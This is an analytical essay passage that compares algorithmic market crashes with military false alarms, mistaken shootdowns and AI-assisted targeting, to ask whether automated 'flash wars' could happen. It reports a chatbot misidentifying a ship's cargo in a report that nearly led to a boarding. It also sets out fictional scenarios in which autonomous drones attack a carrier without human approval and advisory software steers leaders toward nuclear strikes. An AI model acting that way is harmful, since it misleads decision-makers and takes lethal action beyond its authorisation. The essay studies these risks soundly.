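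The message appeared at 1:07 p.m. By 1:12 p.m., according to its own news story, the Associated Press (2013) had issued a statement that the report was false. The White House also denied it. The episode is the best example here of new information ending a fall. A trader who waited five minutes before acting on the tweet would have seen the correction and had no reason to sell. But waiting works only if a trusted source can correct a false report in time, and here the AP, as the victim of the hack, could do so at once. If the report had been true, a trader who waited would have sold after everyone else and at a worse price. Each firm therefore has a reason to act first, even if all of them would be better off waiting.

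### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The fall in the false-tweet case had a known trigger. But on 15 October 2014, the market for US government bonds, one of the largest and busiest in the world, had a sharper disturbance that investigators could not explain.

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m. on 15 October, the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02 to 1.86 percent, and by 9:45 it was back to 1.99. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. It had exceeded that on only three days since 1998, each time after major news about economic policy. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, which came out an hour before the sudden move. Going by past reactions, the report should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage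 points.

Staff from five American agencies studied confidential records of individual trades for the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) and found no single cause. The number of waiting orders had shrunk to about a fifth of its usual level, while trading had risen to between six and ten times the average. Banks that normally acted as dealers offered worse prices and, for a while, had almost nothing for sale. Firms trading with their own money, many of them at high speed, did nearly three quarters of the trading in the ten-year bond as its price rose.

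The investigators also examined individual algorithms and found that, as prices rose, these firms' more aggressive purchases mostly added to bets they had already made rather than offsetting earlier sales. These purchases amplified the movement, and programs that buy more of something as its price rises can create a loop with a gain above 1. But other programs in the same group of firms damped the movement by selling to anyone who wanted to buy, and the group's total holdings hardly changed. The records do not show why the price reversed after six minutes.

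The swing reversed without a trading halt or any obvious news. Some firms switched off their automatic pricing and quoted by hand, but trading continued throughout, and the main trading platforms did not cancel any trades. Just before the sharp move, traders cancelled so many orders that the futures exchange took longer than usual to process new ones. This accidental delay did not prevent the swing, but it is poor evidence about a designed delay because it was a symptom of overload.

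*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* argues that interactions between algorithms make markets more opaque, so it becomes difficult to isolate what any one firm contributed. This would be harder in a military crisis, because each government would have its own systems' records but would have to guess at its rival's, probably while deciding whether to retaliate.

### Thousands of tiny crashes

Market disturbances lasting minutes are rare, but much shorter ones are common. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors counted 18,520 sudden jumps in the prices of individual shares, each a move of at least 0.8 percent in one direction, over at least ten trades, within a second and a half. Few people can notice such a move before it is over. Johnson's group concluded that at these speeds markets had entered an "all-machine phase", in which many small orders from fast programs drive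 the price.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested this explanation on the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. If programs were reacting to each other, the price should have moved in many small steps. They found 5,529 jumps of at least 0.8 percent. In about 60 percent of these, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 percent, and in more than 40 percent, a single order moved it by at least 0.8 percent. A person could have placed such an order. They concluded that most of these events need not involve feedback between fast programs, though their data recorded times only to the nearest second.

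More precise data support this finding. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked at 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase overstates how much the market changed, because 444 of the 2021 jumps were in the shares of one company, American Airlines, on a single day of frantic trading. The typical gap between the best buying and selling prices began to widen before a jump started. Many jumps came around the opening and closing of the main trading day, when few orders were waiting. The researchers think the usual cause is a brief shortage of waiting orders, after traders cancel theirs and someone then places an order the market cannot absorb, but they do not rule out other causes. Thomas Guhr worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

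Both are good evidence against treating every sudden jump as a small flash war, but weaker evidence that programs were not reacting to each other at all. A single large order moves the price a long way only if the other orders have gone, and programs may have cancelled those orders because other programs were cancelling theirs. Records of trades and best prices do not show who cancelled what, or why. Henrichs and colleagues say that complete order-book records would help settle the question.

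Whatever starts them, these jumps are over within seconds, before anyone could intervene. Prices do not always return to their earlier level. In the data from 2007 and 2008, about a quarter of the jumps had almost completely reversed after one more trade, but about 30 percent had reversed by less than a fifth even after dozens of trades.

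## Fast errors in military systems and the time people had to catch them

The military errors investigators know most about lasted from several seconds to many hours, longer than the smallest market jumps, and people usually had some chance to stop them. Whether they succeeded depended on how much time they had, what information could have changed their minds, and whether that information reached them.

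### The false attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet missile launch appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks. NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, which had somehow got onto the live warning display. The same picture reached the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

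Programmers had designed the false attack to look real, so the staff could not identify it as false from the display alone, but they could compare the display with sensor data. Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors and radars track the missiles, and some of this data reached the command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the result in a memo to President Carter, published in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while working radars had detected none. In less than six minutes, an emergency conference concluded that the warning was false. Nobody called the next-level conference, which would have included the president.

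Six minutes is comfortable if missiles take half an hour to arrive, but submarines could fire from much closer. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, one American radar system of the period gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine launch. If the submarine missiles on the display had been real, the officers might have used up most of their warning time deciding whether to believe the display.

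Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later told a story about a false missile warning to Robert Gates, a colleague and future CIA director. In his account, his assistant woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 missiles were coming. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for confirmation before calling him. In a second call, the reported number rose to 2,200. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Brzezinski heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

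Accounts of the alarm disagree on important details. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time NORAD took to become confident that there was no attack at eight minutes, not six. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks, in secret, about something Carter could easily check, so his version is the better evidence on this point. He did admit that other forces had moved. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, although Carter was not aboard.

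The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and attributes the false alarm to test software, not a wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty did not need to know the cause because they only had to establish that no missiles were coming, whereas Knight Capital's staff had to find the fault before they could stop it.

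### Two more alarms in June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), whose staff saw no launches. The false data came only on the line from NORAD's computers, not from the sensors, and different command posts saw different numbers. The senators' report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that every command post had recognised the error within minutes.

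The Pacific Command's flying headquarters still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Preparations for takeoff had begun when officers called a conference about the threat, and the procedure continued even though the confirmation came in time to stop it.

Investigators traced the fault to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. To check that its communication lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the cause. The error came back, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

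Two of the repairs bear on delay. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, they first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This check built in a delay that lasted as long as the comparison took, and an officer who saw the same missiles in both sets of data could act at once.

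The staff were also used to questioning sensor data. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about odd sensor readings and another 78, about one every five days, about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four in 1979 and 1980 that reached the next level, and none that reached the president. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought this familiarity was dangerous and wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The two senators worried about whether officers busy sorting out false data would have recognised a real attack that began at the same time.

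Officers also had reason to doubt a sudden attack because, although relations between Washington and Moscow were poor in late 1979, the two countries were not in a military crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the same error might have led more nervous officials to launch bombers or worse if it had occurred during serious tension or coincided with a Soviet missile test.

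### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker that received the warning, refused to report it as a confirmed attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and his screen showed far fewer. He had minutes at most, because his superiors would have needed part of the missiles' half-hour flight to decide on a response, but he already had the information that changed his mind.

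Petrov expected a real attack to be large, and his test worked because the false one was small. The false alarm of 1979 showed an attack of the size he expected, and an officer relying on his reasoning alone would have believed it. The same reasoning could lead an officer to dismiss a real but limited strike. Independent sensors are a better safeguard than one officer's idea of how the enemy would behave.

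Petrov did not control any missiles, and officers or politicians above him might also have doubted the warning. Popular versions of the story nonetheless credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Arab News, for instance, writes that his decision prevented a mistaken retaliatory strike. Petrov's own claim was narrower. He told the BBC 30 years after the incident that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. If he was right about his superiors, he was the only real check among the Soviet Union's several layers of human approval.

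### The Chinese ship of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), by Lillis and Cohen. Of CNN's sources, all anonymous, four said the military had planned to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

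Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports, citing CNN, that the analyst, who worked for a special operations command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN's sources could not say whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

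The report's format probably contributed to the harm. Commanders are used to trusting reports that look like this one, and they could not have known from the layout that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. NORAD had a similar problem in 1980, when its test messages looked like attack warnings, and solved it by making the test messages look different. American officials told CNN that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had no common rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

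It is unclear how long the officials had, but preparing a boarding team and getting aircraft into position suggests at least hours, so they had far more time than the officers at NORAD in 1979 and still came close to acting. At NORAD, contradicting data reached the command posts automatically, while in this case somebody had to decide to re-examine the evidence, with no timer to prompt them. A compulsory pause might have given the officials a better chance of catching the error, but they could as easily have spent it preparing the boarding.

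The headline of Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, overstates the evidence. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one unnamed source. Boarding the ship could have led to fighting, or to an apology once the boarding party opened the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not find out what it was carrying, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* says US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to the agency. The story is specific enough to take seriously, but no document or named official has publicly confirmed it.

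### Three aircraft shot down by mistake

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew fired about seven minutes after take-off. The US Navy's investigators found that the captain had by then known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

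During that time his crew told him that a fighter was descending towards the ship. But the ship's combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. This information could have saved the airliner, and anyone who looked at the right display could have found it within seconds, but in the confusion of the battle some of the crew misread or misreported it. The crew also sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

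The crew misread correct data from the machine, so automation bias does not explain the case. A longer wait would have helped only if someone had used it to read the altitude again. The captain also believed that he could lose his ship if he waited.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to catch their system's error. It had mistaken the aircraft for a missile because of the aircraft's flight path. The Tornado's device for identifying it as friendly gave no reply, probably because of a fault. The battery was also waiting for part of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was flying nearby.

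A British military inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest support for simple delay in any of these cases, because the system would have corrected the error without anyone having to look for it. But the crew could not have known that, and if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, the same wait might have killed them.

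Minutes after Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not get through to his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

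Iran's civil aviation investigators later reported that the unit had misaligned its radar, so the aircraft seemed to be coming from a different direction, and that the operator fired without the required approval. The Canadian government, many of whose citizens and residents were on the flight, considered this account incomplete. If it is broadly right, the unit's rules required a second person's approval before firing, but the equipment let the operator fire without it.

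Iran's government also had hours, rather than seconds, to close the airspace over Tehran to civilian flights. That would have kept the airliner on the ground, where the operator could not have misidentified it. Debates about decision time tend to focus on the operator, who often has less time than anyone else involved.

### The ship that did not shoot

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The frigate's crew had followed the jet on radar for several minutes and were asking it by radio to identify itself. They did not realise the jet had fired until a lookout saw a missile seconds before it hit. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but the crew had not set it to fire by itself, and the Stark fired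 nothing in its own defence.

The attack on the Stark is the obvious warning against a rule that always makes people wait, though it is not quite a test of one, because nobody had ordered the crew to hold their fire and the Navy's investigators blamed the captain and his officers for failing to use defences they were free to use. Firing at the jet while it was still unidentified would have risked the kind of mistake the Vincennes's crew later made. But the crew could have turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, or switched the gun to automatic as the jet came closer, with much less risk.

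The two disasters are probably connected. After the Stark failed to respond in time, the Navy pressed its captains to defend their ships sooner, and the Vincennes was in the same waters less than 14 months later. No one can show that its captain would have waited longer without that pressure, but it plausibly contributed to his firing too soon.

### Choosing targets faster in the Iran war

These emergencies were over in minutes because an aircraft or missile seemed to be on its way. Armed forces have also been shortening the time they take to decide on attacks they initiate themselves. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by two academics for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes how this happened. In the Second World War, choosing a bombing target, from taking photographs to assembling the intelligence file, could take weeks or months. That pace was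 useless in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, which could be miles away by the time American radar had located them. By November 2002, the CIA could find a man in Yemen with a drone's camera and kill him with a missile from the same drone.

The United States has confirmed that it used AI in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped process large volumes of data and could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

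Cooper gave no measurements, and he was talking about sifting data, not approving strikes. If software does in seconds the sifting that used to take a day, commanders could in principle use some of the saved time to check the results. But Cooper's stated aim was to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and the Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy that "speed wins". Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

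Faster processing can also produce more targets, so that each gets less attention. According to press reports rather than a published military record, analysts using AI in Israel's war in Gaza went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Georgetown University researchers found in 2024 that one US Army corps had used AI to cut the team it needed for intelligence processing from 2,000 people to 20. This saves labor, but it leaves far fewer people to notice something odd.

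Claims about particular strikes are much less certain than claims about the general use of AI. A former Israeli intelligence agent said that it took only 60 seconds to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. He could have meant the strike itself, which officers may have spent months preparing.

On the same day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from at least 168 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI to select the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school and that its computer systems did not exchange information. Report's Russian-language article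 *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) cites CNN for a harsher account, in which commanders ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date.

Three Democratic senators asked for an investigation into the Minab strike and the Chinese ship. Their letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated maps at Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish these failures.

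If either account of the analyst's warning is true, someone in the American system had information that could have spared the school, but the people who approved the strike either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it. That could have happened without any AI, but faster targeting leaves less time for such a warning to reach the right person. Investigators may also struggle to establish AI's role in a given strike, because the American armed forces say they cannot tell which of their attacks involved it.

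### No confirmed exchange between automated forces

None of these incidents was a flash war, because no automated system on the other side is known to have responded. Iran took its complaint about flight 655 to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice. If the Chinese ship had been boarded, the Chinese government would have decided how to respond, presumably at the pace governments usually make such decisions.

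The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came closest to mutual escalation, because they made American forces do things that the Soviet Union might have detected. Afterwards, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own on alert, and so start a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. In November 1979 a computer error moved American forces within minutes, but it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed anything before American newspapers reported it. The known Soviet response followed those reports. It was a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, which reached Washington through an ambassador five days after the alarm. Brezhnev called the alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger".

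The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because governments keep such incidents secret, sometimes for decades. The public did not learn of one American false alert, on 28 May 1980, until 2012.

The time people had did not reliably predict how these cases ended. Officers at NORAD dismissed a false attack within minutes because they received independent data without having to ask for it. The officials dealing with the Chinese ship apparently had hours, but they nearly acted on an unchecked report.

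| Case | Time people had | Information that could have changed their minds | Did it reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Minutes; judged false in under six | Satellites and radars detected no missiles | Yes, within about a minute |
| SAC, June 1980 | Minutes | Sensors detected nothing; command posts saw different numbers | Yes, but after bomber crews had started their engines |
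| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | The supposed attack was far too small | Yes, it was on his screen |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Several minutes to watch the jet, seconds after seeing a missile | The jet had fired | Only seconds before the first hit |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code | It was in the ship's system, but the captain heard the opposite |
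| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | A change in the aircraft's flight path | No, the crew fired first |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Ten seconds, according to Iran | The aircraft's true direction, or a reply from superiors | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unclear, probably hours | A chatbot had misidentified the cargo | Yes, shortly before the planned boarding |

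## How a flash war is supposed to unfold, and how far the market comparison holds

In each of the accidents and false alarms of the last 50 years, only one side's machines went wrong, so descriptions of how two sides' machines might escalate together come from scenarios, some of them openly fictional. Most of these scenarios have the same six steps, and each step depends on an assumption.

| Step | What has to be true |
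|---|---|
| Something ambiguous happens, such as a collision at sea | Forces are close together and tense enough for an accident to look like an attack |
| One side's system reads it as hostile | No other sensor or analyst corrects the reading in time |
| That side responds automatically or after a brief review | Commanders have let the system act, or trust its advice enough not to check it |
| The rival's system detects the response and reads it as hostile | The response is visible and looks like preparation for an attack |
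| The exchange spreads to other forces, places or kinds of weapon | The forces share networks or commanders, or the fighting threatens something one side cannot afford to lose |
| People fail to stop it | They lack time, information or a way to reach the other side |

Escalation also needs a loop gain above 1, which here means that each side answers with more force than it has just seen.

If each of the six assumptions had an even chance of being true, all six would hold in about one ambiguous event in 64. At 90 percent each, they would all hold slightly more than half the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation unrealistically assumes that the six are independent. In a severe crisis, forces move closer together, suspicious readings become more likely and commanders loosen controls, so most of the chances rise at once. Years of harmless sensor errors in peacetime are therefore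 weak evidence about the risk during a crisis.

The machine's reading of the situation is a weak point. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the dangers of AI-powered weapons, and no system has data from the start of a war between today's great powers. The rival's reading depends partly on what it believes about the other side's machines. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a state's perception of AI's capabilities probably matters as much for stability as the capabilities themselves. A government that believes its enemy has removed human restraint may strike first, even if the belief is wrong.

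### Swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer describe the version of a flash war that depends most on weapons, in which a glint of sunlight could start a battle between two drone swarms. Swarms 500 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 20 metres a second, would meet in 12.5 seconds, and a bullet would cross the gap much sooner. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep control only where a few seconds of radio delay and a few minutes of thought would not lose the battle.

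This version requires autonomous weapons. If a person has to approve each shot, a glint of sunlight leads to a request for approval and perhaps the loss of a swarm, but the machines cannot start shooting at each other on their own. Altmann and Sauer say that the mechanism works only if both sides have such weapons.

Some of what they say about the drones weakens their case. They expect many drones to be cheap and disposable, and a commander who can accept losing a swarm has less reason to let it shoot at the first sign of danger. They also report that supporters of autonomous weapons say a machine can delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. Very small drones would carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most, so an accidental battle between two such swarms might destroy little except the drones.

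The battle would have to spread to become a war. Altmann and Sauer point out that swarms could attack the antennas, sensors and command systems that nuclear forces depend on. Even if such an attack was unlikely to disarm a country, the possibility would make its leaders more nervous. A government that saw two swarms fighting near one of these sites would worry about its nuclear forces as well as its drones.

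### Leaders who follow the software's advice

Price and colleagues describe a fictional war that takes less than two hours. The United States and China both have software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends strategy. Neither system can order a lethal attack, but China has allowed its software to raise the readiness of logistics, cyber, space and energy systems on its own.

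| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:35 | A Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons equipment on board |
| 4:47 | The American system reports Chinese cyber intrusions, automatic logistics activity and satellite manoeuvres |
| 5:00 | American commanders and the White House are discussing a response |
| 5:05 | The Chinese system reports a rise in American military communications |
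| 5:15 | American leaders order a show of force, as their system recommended |
| 5:20 | Chinese leaders approve a limited first strike, as their system recommended |
| 5:20:07 | The American system warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 6:24 | The fighting has stopped, and millions are dead |

The American system treats the Chinese system's automatic preparations as a warning sign. American leaders then take time to talk, which adds to the communications traffic that the Chinese system treats as a warning sign. Nothing malfunctions, and the American system even predicts correctly that China will answer a limited nuclear strike in kind without attacking the American mainland.

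This scenario depends on people trusting advice they cannot check. Price and colleagues compare the leaders to drivers who follow a map app because it is usually right, without knowing how it chose the route. They also cite the Man Group, an investment company that quarantined a trading system because its engineers could not explain its trades, then adopted it after test runs made consistent profits. But a fund can judge a program by thousands of past trades, while leaders have no comparable record for advice about nuclear strikes.

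The last few minutes of the story are hard to believe. Seven seconds after Chinese leaders approve the strike, missiles are 73 seconds from the Philippines. A missile at Mach 5, the usual threshold for hypersonic, covers about 125 kilometres in that time, so the launchers would have to be close by or the missiles much faster. American leaders also have no need to order a nuclear strike before the missiles land, because an attack on bases in the Philippines could not destroy American missile submarines at sea, which could still retaliate the next day. The story does not give the time of their decision, so they may have most of an hour. They could still act too soon out of fear.

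James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, has published a very similar story at least three times. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) sets it in the Taiwan Strait in 2025. His book *AI and the Bomb* opens with a flash war in the same year, according to a review in Arms Control Today, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) moves the events to 2030. He adds deepfakes and an autonomous American bomber. But the main events, from a collision at sea to a limited nuclear exchange, are the same as in the 2018 story, so the repetition is not independent support for the scenario.

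One of the 2024 version's stated assumptions is that both countries have put AI decision-making technology into the networks that control their nuclear weapons. Yet the Americans in the story designed their system to help with logistics, cyber operations, space and energy management, so leaders who take its nuclear advice are using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Johnson says his scenarios illustrate an argument and do not predict events. In a note, he acknowledges that commanders might gain time to think and so avert the war. In the 2022 article, he also wrote that AI could improve commanders' view of events and give them more time to decide.

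### A drone attack during an invasion

In another scenario from 2024, Johnson combines autonomous weapons with human misjudgement. In it, China invades Taiwan in 2030. Chinese drones that are low on power and out of contact with their controllers receive a warning that an American aircraft carrier is nearby. They attack and disable it without human approval. The Pentagon sends a bomber to attack the naval base on Hainan Island where China keeps its nuclear-armed submarines. China's leaders believe the United States is trying to destroy their nuclear deterrent. They attack American bases in Japan and Guam, and explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii to disable electronics.

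Only part of this scenario is a flash war. Chinese leaders invaded Taiwan on purpose, and American leaders chose a target that China could easily mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. The main escalation caused by the machines was the attack on the carrier, which neither government had ordered.

Requiring a person to approve every shot would prevent the battle between swarms and might save the carrier, but it would not stop the war that Price and colleagues describe. In their scenario, leaders had 40 minutes after the collision to question the software's advice or telephone the other side before the first American order. Price and colleagues think the nuclear exchange would probably not have happened if the two systems had recommended talking to the adversary.

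### What carries over from markets

Military forces can escalate by reacting to each other even without automation. In February 2018, according to The Forge, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then attacked the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the attack. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. Each response gave the other side a reason to do more, as in the booksellers' price war. But Israel's leaders chose their responses, so the case is evidence for the feedback loop but not for how fast it would run if automated.

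As Scharre noted, rivals hide their software in war, as they do in trading, so nobody can test two sides' systems together in advance. Price and colleagues add that deterrence depends on understanding how an enemy thinks. In the Cold War, American and Soviet experts studied the personalities of each other's leaders, but if designers cannot fully explain their own AI system, the other side has little hope of understanding it. Even an inquiry afterwards might fail. Investigators of the 2010 crash had trading records from every side, but the governments in the 2018 story cannot reconstruct even their own systems' reasoning.

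Similar designs are a weaker parallel with markets. Trading programs that follow the same signals can all sell at once. Military systems may also resemble each other, since Altmann and Sauer expect them to use a lot of civilian technology, and software is easy to copy or steal. Two similar systems could share a fault, such as treating any sudden increase in radio traffic as preparation for an attack. But they could also share a tendency to wait, and the public does not know how alike rival systems are.

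Speed brings rewards in both markets and war. Price and colleagues describe automated trading as an arms race in which a faster program usually helps the firm that owns it, even if errors in many programs could together damage the economy. No firm wants to give up its program first. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described a similar problem in 2016. He said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare, but that it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor more willing to delegate.

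Armed forces are under less constant pressure to be fast than trading firms are. A trading firm can lose money every day by being slow, but slowness doesn't hurt an army until it fights. Governments therefore have more freedom to hold back. But armed forces at peace lack the daily evidence that trading firms get of how their programs behave against real rivals.

### Where the comparison fails

No authority can halt two armies the way an exchange halts trading, and Scharre identified this as the comparison's main weakness. Russia's intervention in 2018 is the nearest equivalent in these cases, but Russia could not switch off both sides' weapons, and no outside power could do so in a war between the United States and China.

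Exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, but no government can undo the sinking of a ship. It can decide not to retaliate, or to retaliate less. After Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone in 2019, the United States called off an air strike and launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. In 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on it, and no armed exchange followed. The Forge uses both cases to argue that leaders take greater risks when an aircraft has no crew. The cases also show that a government can hold back more easily when it has lost only a machine. Holding back would be much harder after an attack on a carrier with thousands of people aboard.

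A flash crash usually reverses because low prices attract buyers. In a nuclear confrontation, the closest equivalent to those buyers is fear of further escalation, but scholars disagree about how reliable it is. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability–instability paradox. If two countries can destroy each other, both will avoid all-out war, but each may feel safer starting smaller fights. The most common reading is that fear of nuclear war keeps those fights small. Johnson prefers another reading, in which states deliberately raise the risk of losing control to win concessions, so even a small fight could become nuclear. He offers his two scenarios in support, but they cannot settle the question because he chose how they end.

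Enemies also mean to harm each other, whereas most traders want to make money and gain nothing from a general collapse. An enemy may send false signals to make the other side's systems fail. A third party could do the same to start a war between two others, which scholars call catalytic war. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a mild real case. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false. This ended the matter because neither side had automated its reply and both had time to read the correction.

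Hostile states still share some interests. Both sides would lose a nuclear war, so each has a reason to help the other avoid a mistake. Competing traders often lack that reason, because one trader's loss can be another's gain.

### Why war may be too slow for this

A trading program can sell shares within milliseconds, but moving ships and troops takes much longer. A carrier travelling at 30 knots covers about 1,300 kilometres a day and needs more than a week to cross the Pacific, and a large ground force can take weeks to move. During that time leaders can investigate, talk and change their minds. Sceptics also point out that leaders choose wars, usually over matters such as territory or the survival of their government. A software error may frighten them or give them an excuse to fight, but it gives them no reason to keep fighting once they know what happened.

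The sceptical case is strongest for nuclear weapons. A country whose forces can survive an attack gains little by retaliating before the incoming missiles arrive. If the attack is small, the country can wait and see what was hit. If the attack aims to destroy its whole arsenal, the enemy has probably made huge preparations, and a few more minutes of checking won't change the choice much. If the warning is false, retaliating early starts the war. Leaders therefore have good reason to wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack, and AI could help them by spotting false alarms sooner. This reasoning is weaker for a country with a small arsenal in known locations, because its leaders may fear that they will have no weapons left if they wait.

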